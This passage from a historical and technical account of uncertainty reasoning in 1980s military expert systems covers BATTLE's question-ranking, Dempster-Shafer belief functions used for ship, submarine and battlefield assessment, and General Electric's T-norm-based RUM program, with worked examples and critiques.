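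The smaller of the two probabilities is the highest that "A and B" can have, and the larger is the lowest that "A or B" can have. The rules are therefore exact only when one condition never occurs without the other. Of 1,000 ship contacts, 128 produce both reports. The minimum rule gives 280, while multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, gives about 90.

Slagle and Halpern preferred multiplication because it uses all the conditions. Under the minimum rule, if one condition has a probability of 0.5, raising the other from 0.66 to 0.99 has no effect on the conclusion. This also affects which questions a program asks, and they noted that PROSPECTOR picked arbitrarily among the conditions of such a rule.

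### BATTLE

James Slagle and his colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington used PROSPECTOR's updating method in BATTLE, a program that advised the Marine Corps on which weapons should fire at which targets. The officer who made these decisions received reports of friendly and enemy movements, assigned artillery units to targets in order of priority, and chose the type of shell and number of volleys. According to JAYCOR's *Knowledge Engineering for the Marine Artillery Consultant Decision Aid* (1985), a contractor's report on BATTLE and a related program, the officer's workload varied widely, and the laboratory hoped an expert system could help when it was heavy.

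*Decision support system for fire support command and control* (Slagle, Gaynor and Hamburger, 1983) describes a plan for BATTLE to use reports that forward observers would send from digital terminals. In a sample session that JAYCOR reproduced, a user typed in the information. For each friendly unit, the user entered a name, map coordinates and one of six types, from a 60-millimeter mortar to naval gunfire. For each target, the user entered a name, coordinates, composition and value. The target was half 130-millimeter and half 152-millimeter artillery, and the user gave it a value of 65.

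Slagle and Hamburger (1985), in *An expert system for a resource allocation problem*, describe a program that allocated weapons to targets in two phases. It first calculated how effective each weapon would be against each target, using a network that a military expert had built in advance. The network's links included PROSPECTOR's Bayesian rules, logical operators and functions that the expert defined. The program then searched a tree of possible allocations for the plan with the greatest expected reduction in the total value of the targets.

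The second phase is necessary because assigning each weapon its own best target may not give the best overall plan. Suppose a howitzer battery and a mortar face two targets worth 65 and 40. The battery would destroy 60 percent of the first target's value or 80 percent of the second's, and the mortar 50 percent of the first or 10 percent of the second. Each weapon does the most damage to the first target. If both fire at it, and the mortar destroys half of the value the battery leaves, the expected reduction in target value is 52. Moving the battery to the second target raises the total to 64.5.

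There are ten billion ways to assign each of ten weapons to one of ten targets, so BATTLE used the effectiveness figures to decide which branches of the search tree to explore. JAYCOR's staff added an alarm that stopped the search after a set time and returned the best plan found so far. A display showed the plan as lines between weapons and targets, which novice users found much easier to follow than columns of numbers.

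Expert-defined functions let engineers represent quantities that are not probabilities, such as the relative size of two forces, but they also removed the requirement that the numbers be consistent with one another. The Marine Artillery Consultant, a related program, calculated effectiveness from equations with several variables in the exponents. When programmers replaced the equations but kept the old tables, one exponent that should have been small was always above 80, and the program's answers varied wildly until someone corrected the tables.

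### Choosing the next question

Questions and answers took up most of the time in a consultation, and a commander under fire could not answer hundreds of questions. BATTLE ranked its questions by merit, a measure Slagle had devised in the 1960s for a program that proved theorems and played the board game Kalah. Booker and Hota's *Probabilistic Reasoning About Ship Images* defines merit as the expected change in the top conclusion divided by the expected cost of getting the answer. Their ship classifier first ran on BATTLE's version of the PROSPECTOR method.

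Slagle and Halpern calculated it as a product. The first factor, the self-merit, is an expert's estimate of how far an answer is likely to change the proposition in question, per unit of cost. A yes-or-no question that any user can answer has a high self-merit, and a request for a whole table of numbers has a low one. The other factors, the link-merits, measure how strongly each proposition on the way to the top affects the next. For a PROSPECTOR rule the formula is:

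link-merit = slope × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

Here p is the probability of the hypothesis given all the evidence so far, q is its probability given this one piece of evidence, and the slope is that of the interpolation line.

Before any answers in the ship example, p and q are both 0.2, so the link-merits are the slopes, 0.44 for report A and 0.32 for report B. Suppose the question about the emission takes twice as much effort to answer, so that its self-merit is 1 and that of the question about the merchant lanes is 2. The merits are then 0.44 and 0.63, and the program asks about the lanes first. If the contact is outside the lanes, the probability of a warship rises to 0.43 and the merit of the emission question rises to 0.68, because the same evidence can shift a probability near one half further than one near zero. If the contact is inside the lanes, the merit of the emission question falls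 to 0.27. If the user had set the cutoff at 0.3, the program would ask about the emission only when the contact was outside the lanes.

The bend in PROSPECTOR's line is a problem here too, because the slope differs on each side of the prior and an unanswered question normally sits exactly at its prior. Slagle and Halpern used the average of the two slopes at that point and gave more weight to one of them as the probability moved away, at a rate they set arbitrarily.

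PROSPECTOR had its own formula for choosing questions, but it compared only the pieces of evidence under one hypothesis at a time and never returned to a part of the network it had finished. With merit, a program could compare questions anywhere in the network. Slagle and Halpern conceded that jumping between topics might confuse the user, but they expected the time saved to be worth it.

They tested merit against PROSPECTOR's formula on a network with one hypothesis and two equally strong pieces of evidence, and concluded that merit was better at finding the more influential one. The test was unfair because it judged influence by the effect of small changes, which is what merit measures by definition, and because it set every self-merit to 1. In one case, the first piece of evidence was already 99 percent certain to be false and the second was unknown. Merit ranked the first higher, while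 PROSPECTOR's formula ranked the second higher. PROSPECTOR's ranking was better, since a definite answer about the first would change the hypothesis's probability by only 0.016 on average, against 0.15 for the second. A realistic self-merit would have corrected merit's ranking, so the method depended heavily on the expert who supplied that value.

Merit also measures how far an answer would move a conclusion, not whether it would change the plan. In the howitzer battery example, raising the battery's effectiveness against the first target from 60 to 70 percent would not change the best allocation, so a question that could make no larger difference would waste the commander's time.

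Slagle and Gaynor (1983) reported in *Expert System Consultation Control Strategy* that, in their experience with BATTLE, merit directed consultations efficiently. JAYCOR's evidence is mostly about usability. Marines and laboratory staff tried the software, and programmers kept what these users liked and changed or removed what they did not. In September 1983 the Chief of Naval Research attended a demonstration of the Marine Artillery Consultant, which JAYCOR says was well received. These reactions are good evidence that officers could use such programs, but they provide little evidence about whether BATTLE's plans were better than those of an experienced artillery officer. Testing that would have required comparing the two on the same targets.

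## Belief functions and the combining of sensor reports

Certainty factors and PROSPECTOR's odds both break down when a program must choose among several mutually exclusive ship types. Dempster-Shafer theory avoids this problem by starting from a complete list of the types. It also lets an analyst assign support to a group of types without dividing it among them, which was its main attraction for military users. Dillard noted that an analyst looking at evidence will typically conclude "It's probably not a merchant", without identifying which of the other types the contact is.

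Saffiotti's *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty* traces the theory of belief functions to work by the statistician Arthur Dempster in the 1960s. Glenn Shafer, one of Dempster's students, recast it in 1976 for finite lists of possibilities.

### Masses on sets of possibilities

The analyst begins with a frame of discernment, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. For the ship contact, the list could be warship, merchant ship and trawler. The analyst then distributes one unit of belief over the list in portions called masses. A mass can go to a single type, to a set of types or to the whole frame. Mass on the set "warship or trawler" means the evidence points to one of the two but does not favor either. Mass on the whole frame is uncommitted and shows how much the analyst does not know.

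For example, an analyst might put 0.6 on "warship or trawler" because the contact has left the merchant lanes, put 0.1 on "warship" because of a faint radar emission, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Each claim about the contact then has a support, which is the total mass on sets that lie entirely within the claim, and a plausibility, which is the total mass that does not contradict it. Plausibility equals 1 minus the support for the claim's negation.

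| Claim | Support | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Warship | 0.1 | 1 |
| Trawler | 0 | 0.9 |
| Merchant ship | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not a merchant ship | 0.7 | 1 |

The gap between support and plausibility measures ignorance about the claim. The table shows that the analyst has almost no evidence about whether the contact is a trawler, but fairly strong evidence that it is not a merchant ship. If each mass is assigned to a single type rather than a set of types, the two are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

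A probability distribution would have to divide the 0.7 for "not a merchant ship" between warship and trawler. Bayes' rule can still handle such evidence, because a report does not change the odds between warship and trawler if both produce it equally often. But Bayes' rule needs prior odds between the two, which a belief function does not require.

A mass is harder to interpret than a probability. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning*, a paper from SRI, derived masses from ordinary probabilities over states of knowledge. On this reading, a mass of 0.6 on "warship" is the probability that the evidence establishes that the contact is a warship. The remaining 0.4 is the probability that the evidence establishes nothing, not the probability that the contact is something else.

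### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines masses from independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and assigns the product to the possibilities shared by the two sets those masses support.

Suppose the list contains only warship and merchant ship. A radio intercept operator puts 0.6 on "warship" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. A patrol aircraft crew puts 0.5 on "warship" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted.

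| | Crew: warship, 0.5 | Crew: uncommitted, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator: warship, 0.6** | warship, 0.3 | warship, 0.3 |
| **Operator: uncommitted, 0.4** | warship, 0.2 | uncommitted, 0.2 |

The three products for "warship" add up to 0.8, and 0.2 stays uncommitted. MYCIN's formula for agreeing evidence, x + y − xy, gives the same result.

Suppose the crew puts its 0.5 on "merchant ship" instead. The product of 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.3, which can't be assigned to any type of ship because no contact is both a warship and a merchant ship. This 0.3 is the conflict between the sources. The other products are 0.3 for "warship", 0.2 for "merchant ship" and 0.2 uncommitted, which add up to 0.7. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other products by 0.7, a step called normalization. The result is 0.43 for "warship", 0.29 for "merchant ship" and 0.29 uncommitted. The plausibility of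 "warship" is therefore 0.71, and that of "merchant ship" is 0.57.

In general, if the sources assign masses m₁ and m₂, the combined mass of a set C is:

m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs A, B whose overlap is C] / (1 − conflict)

The order in which the reports arrive makes no difference. The rule also does not require a prior probability, which military users liked too, but a prior still matters when one is available. In the earlier example, where one contact in five is a warship, an analyst can enter the prior as a third source, with 0.2 on "warship" and 0.8 on "merchant ship". When the operator and the crew agree, the combined probability that the contact is a warship is 0.56.

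With two possibilities, a mass converts to a likelihood ratio just as a certainty factor does in Heckerman's interpretation. The operator's 0.6 becomes a ratio of 2.5 and the crew's 0.5 a ratio of 2. Under Bayes' rule these multiply to 5, which is equivalent to the combined support of 0.8. That support is therefore not the probability of a warship, which also depends on the prior odds.

### Radar emitters at SRI

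SRI, where PROSPECTOR had been built, became the main center for military uses of the theory. Garvey, Lowrance and Fischler (1981), in *An Inference Technique for Integrating Knowledge from Disparate Sources*, introduced the interval from support to plausibility to represent what a program knows about a claim. They gave rules for extending masses from claims a sensor bears on directly to related claims, and modeled a collection of sensors as an example. Dillard described the application as identifying an emitter (a radar or other transmitter) from several kinds of information.

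To turn a measurement into masses, the program stores a curve for each type showing how often that type produces each value of the measured quantity. It calculates the area under each curve within a strip centered on the measurement, with a width set by the typical measurement error. It then scales the areas so that they add up to 1 minus the mass the engineer wants to leave uncommitted. Dillard later used a similar procedure for ships.

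For example, if the areas for two emitters are 0.3 and 0.1 and the engineer leaves 0.3 uncommitted, the masses are 0.525 and 0.175. The measurement fits one emitter three times as well as the other, but the ratio of their plausibilities is only 0.825 to 0.475, or about 1.7. Leaving mass uncommitted therefore weakens the evidence, which is reasonable if the engineer doubts the stored curves. But the result depends heavily on a number the engineer must choose by judgment.

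SRI developed this work into a research program it called evidential reasoning. *Evidential Reasoning* (Lowrance and Garvey, 1982) described evidence as uncertain, incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, and argued that expert systems needed a way to pool it. *Evidential Reasoning For Geographic Evaluation For Helicopter, Route Planning* (Garvey, 1987) applied the techniques to planning where knowledge of important elements was imprecise. *Automated Argument Construction* (1988) reported successful applications in computer vision, combining sensors and intelligence analysis. This was SRI's own judgment of its work, and it did not necessarily mean that the method had outperformed a probabilistic one.

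### Eighteen types of ship

Dillard's 1982 report used belief functions to repair the inconsistencies in STAMMER2. In a simple example with three rules, a contact's change of course puts 0.3 on "not a merchant ship", and its position outside the merchant lanes puts 0.25 on the same claim. Together these give the claim 0.475, so the plausibility of "merchant ship" is 0.525. A short-range radar detection then puts 0.4 on "submarine", and the plausibility of "merchant ship" falls to 0.315, an adjustment that the original STAMMER2 could not make.

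The full frame had 18 types. Dillard ran the same four reports through versions of the method in STAMMER2 and in ROSIE, a rule language from the Rand Corporation. The program started with rough prior masses. The largest committed mass was 0.13, for "merchant ship", and 0.35 was uncommitted.

1. At 11:10, a radar detected a contact at 11.3 nautical miles, outside the merchant lanes and beyond the reach of any known hostile ship. The most likely type was a fishing boat, with support of 0.12 and plausibility of 0.29.
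2. At 11:20, the contact was moving at about 31 knots. The leading type became a fast-attack or patrol craft, with support of 0.13.
3. At 11:30, it had turned sharply, which put 0.6 on "not a merchant ship".
4. At 11:32, the ship intercepted a Square Tie radar, a type used to control missile fire. The support for a fast-attack craft rose to 0.30 and its plausibility to 0.40.

Both programs produced the same final numbers, and the ranking changed sensibly with each report. But this was a demonstration rather than a test of accuracy, because Dillard had chosen many of the masses arbitrarily.

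The trial also made little use of the theory's main attraction, the ability to assign belief to a set of types without dividing it among them. The programs could handle masses on single types, on "not" a single type and on the whole frame, but not on other sets. The rule for the Square Tie missile radar stated that the contact was a fast-attack craft or another small warship. Dillard had to split its mass of 0.6 into 0.4 for a fast-attack craft and 0.2 for a small fighting ship, which made the radar look like evidence for one type in particular. Putting the whole 0.6 on the pair would have given the fast-attack craft a support of only 0.23 and the pair a support of 0.45.

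Experts also had to state their weights in a form the programs could use. An expert might be 60 percent sure that a contact is not a destroyer and 70 percent sure that it is not a private yacht. These numbers cannot be masses, because they add up to more than 1, but they can be supports. Dillard converted them into 0.6 on "neither a destroyer nor a yacht", 0.1 on "not a yacht" and 0.3 uncommitted. This assumes that the two doubts overlap as much as possible. The same supports are also consistent with a mass as low as 0.3 on "neither".

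Dillard also wanted to use the method to decide which of several current contacts was a ship that the radar had lost earlier. The frame would list each contact, plus "none of these" in case the lost ship was not among them. If the profiles of two contacts both matched the lost ship, the program would assign mass to the pair.

### Where the enemy will attack

Army captain Cleckner (1985) applied the theory to land warfare in *Tactical Evidential Reasoning*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Cleckner wanted to help a division's intelligence analysts recognize the enemy's plans quickly enough for the commander to move reserves. In the main example, a division defending three sectors wants to know where the enemy will attack.

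Cleckner thought belief functions suited the coarse reports an analyst receives. If enemy forces advance along a road between two sectors, the analyst can put mass on "sector 1 or 2" without giving half to each. Cleckner accepted that an analyst with good probabilities for each possibility should use Bayes' rule, but doubted that analysts would have them on a battlefield.

In the worked example, one report assigns 0.6 to "sector 1 or 2" and 0.2 to sector 3. Another assigns 0.3 to "sector 1 or 3" and 0.3 to sector 2. The only conflict, between sector 3 in the first report and sector 2 in the second, is 0.06. After normalization, the support and plausibility are 0.19 and 0.60 for sector 1, 0.26 and 0.60 for sector 2, and 0.15 and 0.30 for sector 3. The support for "sector 1 or 2" is 0.70. Cleckner printed 0.502 for this support, apparently because of an addition error, which also raised the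 printed plausibility of sector 3 from 0.30 to 0.498.

Cleckner also used the combination of sectors 1 and 2 ambiguously, both for an attack in one of the two and for an attack wide enough to cover both. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a set means that exactly one of its members is true, so the analyst would need to list an attack on both sectors as a separate possibility. Listing every such combination for three sectors would expand the frame from three entries to seven.

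Cleckner checked the program against hand calculations but did not test it with analysts. The thesis left the choice of masses to the analyst's judgment and called the task formidable.

### Submarines in Swedish waters

Sweden's National Defence Research Establishment built Dezzy, a prototype for analyzing reports of foreign submarines, around the end of the 1980s. *Beslutsstödssystemet Dezzy*, by Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson, describes how the system estimated the number of submarines present, their locations and their routes. The reports came from sensors and human observers, and each was rated for credibility. If a report was rated 0.6, Dezzy assigned a belief of 0.6 to "submarine here" and left the other 0.4 uncommitted, because the report gave no reason to believe that there was no submarine.

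Dezzy's evidence maps divided the sea into squares of 500 by 500 meters. When a report came in, the program placed its mass in the square it referred to and spread the mass to neighboring squares as time passed, avoiding water that was too shallow. When mass reached a square covered by a sensor that had given no signal, the program reduced it. The analyst saw a colored map of where a submarine could now be, and the colors faded as the report aged.

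For routes, the program compared pairs of reports. Suppose two reports have ratings of 0.6 and 0.5 and are so far apart that the program assigns 0.4 to "no submarine made this journey". The conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. After normalization, the claim that one submarine visited both places has support 0.20 and plausibility 0.68. If the journey is impossible, the conflict is 0.3, and support is 0.43 for "only the better report is true" and 0.29 for "only the other is true", the same numbers as for the operator and the crew who disagreed about the ship.

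Bergsten and colleagues concluded that the approach was useful for analyzing submarine intelligence, at least in peacetime with many observations, but that some problems still needed a great deal of work. They also thought users would need theoretical knowledge and practical experience before the method could have real importance. Their demonstrations used simulated incidents, so they showed how the system handled a set of reports but not how often it would find a real submarine.

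### The number of sets

Each entry added to the frame doubles the number of possible subsets. A frame of three sectors has 7 non-empty subsets, while Dillard's frame of 18 ship types has 262,143. If every non-empty subset had some mass, combining two sources would take about 69 billion multiplications.

Cleckner timed the program on a small computer with 320 kilobytes of memory. Calculating the supports took about 1 second for a frame of three entries and about 100 seconds for nine, the most the memory could hold. Combining the masses was much faster, because the program multiplied only nonzero masses. A few simple reports give mass to only a few sets, so the worst case is far from typical.

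Two shortcuts reduced computing time further by restricting the evidence. Jeffrey Barnett showed in 1981 that if each source supports or opposes a single possibility, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the frame. The program first combines all the evidence for each possibility and, separately, all the evidence against it. It then merges the two results for each possibility and combines the possibilities with one another. Cleckner's version could hold a frame of 1,000 entries.

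Barnett's method excludes most of the sets that made the theory attractive. An analyst can still enter one of Dillard's examples of a typical conclusion, "not a merchant ship", but not the other, "one of the ship types that support submarines".

Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe's shortcut allows some of these sets if they form a tree. Cleckner applied it to an enemy's intentions. One branch contained the aggressive intentions, attack and reinforce. The other contained defend, delay and withdraw, with delay and withdraw grouped again because both involve movement. Evidence could bear on any group in the tree or on its negation. A tree with ten intentions has at most 19 sets, compared with 1,024 subsets in the full theory. Cleckner's version could hold 500 entries.

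This makes some results approximate. If one report supports "defend, delay or withdraw" and another supports "not withdraw", the exact conclusion is "defend or delay". That group is not in the tree, so the program assigns the mass to "defend, delay or withdraw" and loses part of the evidence. Cleckner pointed out that the result sometimes depended on the order of the reports, and that the method could not provide plausibilities, so the analyst no longer saw how much was unknown.

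Cleckner's last remedy was to split a large frame into several small ones. The nine-entry frame contained three sectors for an attack, four other intentions, and the use or non-use of nuclear weapons. Separate frames for sectors, intentions and nuclear weapons took about 1 second each. More fundamentally, the split was necessary because the theory requires the entries in a frame to be mutually exclusive, and these were not, since an enemy can attack sector 1 with nuclear weapons.

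### Independence

Dempster's rule multiplies masses, so it requires independent sources. If the aircraft crew called the contact a warship only because they had heard the intercept operator say so, their report adds no evidence and the support should stay at 0.6, but Dempster's rule would still raise it to 0.8.

Dependence of this kind could easily have distorted Dezzy's results. To decide whether an incident had begun, the program calculated the support for the presence of at least one submarine in an area as 1 minus the product of the reports' uncommitted masses. Twenty reports with a rating of only 0.1 each give a support of 0.88. If a newspaper story had prompted all twenty people to look for periscopes, that figure would be far too high. Bergsten and colleagues warned that dependent sources, such as two signals from the same sensor within a short time, could lead to completely wrong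 conclusions.

Cleckner replied that sensors in different places, with different capabilities, were independent enough, and that even the same sensor could count twice if the target had moved between reports. This is too optimistic where an enemy uses deception, since one convincing decoy can fool several good sensors at once.

Dillard dealt with the problem more carefully. Analysts could group related measurements and assign one set of masses to the whole group. When a program worked out both a contact's type and whether it was the same as an earlier contact, both calculations could use the shared evidence, but neither could use the other's result. For sources that were plainly dependent, Dillard gave a rule from Garvey and colleagues, which takes the largest support and the smallest plausibility. In the example of the crew that repeated the operator's view, the rule correctly gives 0.6.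 But when the operator puts 0.6 on "warship" and the crew puts 0.5 on "merchant ship", it gives "warship" a support of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.5, which is impossible because support cannot exceed plausibility.

Certainty factors and simple Bayesian programs also assumed independence, so the objection applies to them too. But probability offers a better remedy than Dempster's rule, which has no way to use an estimate of how one report depends on another. An engineer using probability who knows that two reports are partly dependent can estimate the probability of one given the other and multiply by that instead.

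### Deciding from an interval

A commander has to compare options before acting, but intervals can overlap. Suppose an officer would send a helicopter to inspect a contact if the probability of a warship were above one half. When the operator and the crew disagree, the interval for "warship" runs from 0.43 to 0.71, which includes one half, so the officer cannot decide by that rule. Saffiotti considered the choice of action an open problem with no general technique.

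Schubert's *Cluster-based Specification Techniques in Dempster-Shafer Theory for an Evidential Intelligence Analysis* describes a later proposal by Thomas Strat, which calculates an interval of expected value for each option and uses an extra parameter to choose a point within it. The officer must still set the parameter, which requires a judgment about the unknown part of the evidence. A Bayesian would have made a similar judgment earlier, in the prior. Supporters of belief functions could answer that a wide interval is itself useful. Cleckner suggested that analysts use it to decide where to point their sensors next.

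### Sources that contradict each other

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, made the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, using an example of two doctors. In a version with ships, the intercept operator puts 0.99 on "warship" and 0.01 on "trawler", and the aircraft crew puts 0.99 on "merchant ship" and 0.01 on "trawler". A trawler is the only possibility that both sources allow, and the product of its masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Normalization divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the combined mass on "trawler" is 1, even though both sources thought a trawler very unlikely.

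Cleckner presented the same numbers and called the result questionable, but defended it as logical if the frame contains every possibility. The operator has ruled out a merchant ship and the crew has ruled out a warship, so if both are right, only a trawler is left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the numbers are treated as likelihoods, so the problem is not unique to Dempster's rule.

A second defense is that no real sensor justifies such masses. If the operator and the crew each leave 1 percent uncommitted and scale down their other masses to match, the result is 0.49 for "warship", 0.49 for "merchant ship" and 0.015 for "trawler", which is a sensible summary of two confident sources that disagree. This defense is strong, and it gives engineers a practical rule that no source should completely rule out a possibility. But the example also shows that a tiny change in the inputs can move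 the mass on "trawler" from 1 to 0.015, and a program needs some protection in case engineers forget the rule.

Cleckner also argued that conflict would shrink as more evidence arrived. That is likely if the early disagreement was due to noise, but not if one sensor is faulty or the enemy is deceiving it. In the extreme case, where one source is certain of "warship" and the other of "merchant ship", the conflict is 1 and Dempster's rule gives no result because it would require dividing by zero. Cleckner answered that analysts should never be so certain on a battlefield.

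It is more useful to treat the conflict as a sign that the reports may describe different objects. Normalization removes the conflict from the final masses, so a program should report it separately. The operator and the crew who put 0.99 on different types may be watching two ships. Schubert credits this idea to Lowrance and Garvey, and used it in a 1994 thesis to sort submarine reports. The program moves reports between groups to reduce the conflict within each group, weighs this against prior beliefs about the number of submarines, and treats each group as a separate submarine.

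The transferable belief model, a later variant of the theory, can also keep the conflict as a separate mass instead of removing it through normalization. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) applies the model to identifying friendly and enemy units. An officer can take high conflict as a warning that something is wrong, but cannot tell from it whether the cause is a second ship, a faulty sensor, a ship type missing from the frame or a warship imitating a merchant.

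## Fuzzy logic and uncertainty rules chosen case by case

MYCIN and PROSPECTOR each applied one set of formulas to every rule. In the mid-1980s, Piero Bonissone and colleagues at General Electric's research center in Schenectady, New York, built a program that let an engineer choose among five sets for each rule. Their formulas came from fuzzy logic, which began as a way to represent vague words.

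### Vague words

One STAMMER2 rule treated a speed above 25 knots as evidence that a contact was not a merchant ship. The rule applied at 25.1 knots but not at 24.9, although the difference has little practical importance. Fuzzy sets, which Zadeh introduced in 1965, allow partial membership. An engineer might set membership in "fast" at 0 up to 15 knots and raise it in a straight line to 1 at 25 knots. A contact at 22 knots is then fast to degree 0.7.

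That 0.7 is a degree of membership in a fuzzy set, not a probability. Bonissone (1991) distinguished the two by where the doubt lies. A probability expresses doubt about whether an object belongs to a sharply defined category. With a fuzzy set, the object's properties may be known exactly, but the category has no sharp boundary. If a contact has a 0.7 probability of being a warship, boarding it will settle the question, and about 70 of 100 such contacts will turn out to be warships. If a contact is fast to degree 0.7, a better speed measurement will not settle whether it counts as fast, because its speed is not in doubt.

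Fuzziness and probability can occur together. If radar data make it equally likely that a contact is moving at 20 or 24 knots, its membership in "fast" is either 0.5 or 0.9, with an average of 0.7.

Bonissone's group also represented the certainties themselves as fuzzy sets. Bonissone and Decker (1986), in *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity*, cited Szolovits and Pauker's observation that people readily describe likelihood in words but resist giving precise numbers. They therefore offered experts a scale of nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", and took the meanings from psychological experiments on how people use such phrases. Values from 0.78 to 0.92 count fully as "most likely", and values slightly outside that range count partially. "Small chance" covers 0.22 to 0.36 in the same way.

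### Rules for AND and OR

A T-norm is a function that gives the certainty of "A and B" from the certainties of A and of B. It has to meet four conditions:

- Combining a certainty with 1 leaves it unchanged.
- Raising either certainty never lowers the result.
- The order of the two does not matter.
- With three or more conditions, the grouping does not matter.

Each T-norm has a corresponding OR operator, called a T-conorm, which negates the inputs, applies the T-norm and negates the result: S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). Suppose an operator is 0.8 certain that a contact is emitting a particular radar signal and 0.7 certain that it is outside the merchant lanes. The three basic T-norms give quite different values for the certainty that both are true.

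| | Formula for AND | 0.8 and 0.7 | Formula for OR | 0.8 or 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.5 | a + b, but at most 1 | 1 |
| T2 | a × b | 0.56 | a + b − ab | 0.94 |
| T3 | the smaller of a and b | 0.7 | the larger of a and b | 0.8 |

If these certainties are probabilities, T1, T2 and T3 differ in how much overlap they assume between the two conditions. Among 100 contacts, of which 80 emit the signal and 70 are outside the lanes, between 50 and 70 must do both. T1 gives the smallest possible overlap, T3 the largest, and T2 the overlap if the two conditions are independent. MYCIN and PROSPECTOR both used T3 for AND, and MYCIN used the T2 formula for OR to combine rules that supported the same conclusion.

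There are infinitely many T-norms between T1 and T3. To find out how many an engineer would need, Bonissone and Decker took nine of them, applied each to every pair of phrases on a verbal scale, and replaced the result with the nearest phrase. For example, on their nine-phrase scale, "most likely" and "meaningful chance" combine to "meaningful chance" under T3 but only to "it may" under T1. With a five-phrase scale, the nine T-norms produced only three different tables of results. With thirteen phrases, five groups of T-norms were enough if the engineer accepted disagreements in up to 12 percent of the combinations. Bonissone and Decker doubted that anyone could use more than nine levels consistently.

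This is a sensible argument against worrying about small differences between formulas. But the experiment compared single combinations, so it does not show that the differences stay small over a long chain of rules.

### RUM

The program was called RUM, for Reasoning with Uncertainty Module. DARPA funded the work through a contract with the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, and General Electric received a patent on it in 1989 (*Reasoning system for reasoning with uncertainty*). *Using T-norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application* (Bonissone, 1987) describes how it worked.

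RUM gave each possible answer, such as "this contact is a merchant ship", a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound measured the evidence for the answer, and the upper bound measured how far the evidence had failed to refute it. An answer with no evidence either way had an interval from 0 to 1. The bounds resemble support and plausibility in Dempster-Shafer theory, but RUM gave each ship type its own interval instead of distributing one unit of belief over a list of types.

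Each rule also had two strengths. Its sufficiency was the certainty of the conclusion if the premise held, and its necessity was the certainty that the conclusion was false if the premise failed. RUM then performed four operations:

1. **Evaluating the premise.** The program applied the rule's T-norm to the lower bounds of the conditions and, separately, to their upper bounds.
2. **Drawing the conclusion.** The lower bound of the conclusion was T(sufficiency, lower bound of the premise). The upper bound was 1 − T(necessity, 1 − upper bound of the premise).
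3. **Adding up rules.** If several rules supported the same conclusion, the program combined their lower bounds with a T-conorm.
4. **Reconciling sources.** If separate sources gave intervals for the same statement, the program kept the part the intervals shared, and flagged a conflict if they shared nothing.

Suppose a rule concludes "warship" from the radar signal and the position outside the lanes, with a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.3. The lower bounds for the two conditions are 0.8 and 0.7, and the upper bounds are 0.9 and 1. RUM's five calculi, two of which lie between the basic three, give these results:

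| Calculus | Lower bound of the premise | Interval for "warship" |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 1 |
| T1.5 | 0.53 | 0.46 to 1 |
| T2 | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| T2.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| T3 | 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

The first of the engineer's two choices was the T-norm for the first two operations, and Bonissone tied this choice to the decision maker's attitude to risk. A cautious commander would want T1, which gives the weakest conclusion and the widest interval, while a bold one would want T3. RUM used T3 by default.

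The second choice was the T-conorm for combining different rules, and it depended on how the rules were related. If two rules support "warship" with 0.5 and 0.4, the combined support is 0.9 if the rules apply in mutually exclusive cases (T1), 0.7 if they are unrelated (T2) and 0.5 if one repeats the other (T3). This helps with STAMMER2's problem with the ship that steers around a storm, because an engineer can pick T3 so that the program counts the storm once.

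Engineers could also give a rule a context, a condition that had to hold before the program used the rule. One of RUM's rules treated a contact that first appeared on radar at close range as a probable submarine, and counted the absence of such a sudden appearance as evidence against a submarine. Its context limited it to radar reports, so RUM did not apply it to sonar reports. A program without contexts might have treated the missing radar detection in a sonar report as evidence.

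### The naval test

Bonissone's group tested RUM with LOTTA, a simulator they had written for games between opposing players who see only part of what is going on. RUM had about forty rules for the early stages of situation assessment: turning sensor reports into tracks, deciding which tracks belonged to the same vessel, and classifying the vessel. The group adapted its scenario from the one the Naval Ocean Systems Center had used for STAMMER and STAMMER2.

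A missile cruiser with a surface radar and a passive sensor faced two vessels, one using a navigational radar and the other using no sensor. The cruiser ran its sensors twice, and the group then asked RUM for the class of the first vessel. RUM gave "merchant ship" an interval from 0.69 to 1, "submarine" 0 to 0.2, and "fishing boat" 0 to 0.02. The vessel was a merchant ship. It was fairly close to a shipping lane, was moving at a typical merchant speed, and was not maneuvering or trying to evade the cruiser's radar. A fishing boat was very unlikely because the vessel was too big, too far from the fishing grounds and using a radar.

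The evidence against "submarine" came from the close-range radar rule, but the published numbers are inconsistent. The rule's necessity was "small chance", which is at most about 0.4 on Bonissone and Decker's scale, so RUM's formula should have left the upper bound for "submarine" at about 0.6 or higher. The published upper bound of 0.2 would require a necessity of 0.8. Perhaps the rule was misprinted, or the group had changed the meaning of "small chance".

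Bonissone called the experiment complete but "certainly not a complex one". It showed that the parts of the program worked together and that a user could trace an answer back to the rules behind it. The published result is one correct answer to one question. Bonissone reported no error rate, no comparison with STAMMER2 or a human officer, and no rerun of the scenario with a different calculus, which would have tested the program's distinctive feature. The engineers also chose each calculus by hand, and rules to select one automatically were planned for the next phase.

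### RUMrunner and the Pilot's Associate

Two years later, in *Now that I Have a Good Theory of Uncertainty* (1989), Bonissone argued that the theory was only part of the job. In air combat the situation can change about as fast as a program can work out an answer, so the program has to revise old conclusions with little computation and meet deadlines.

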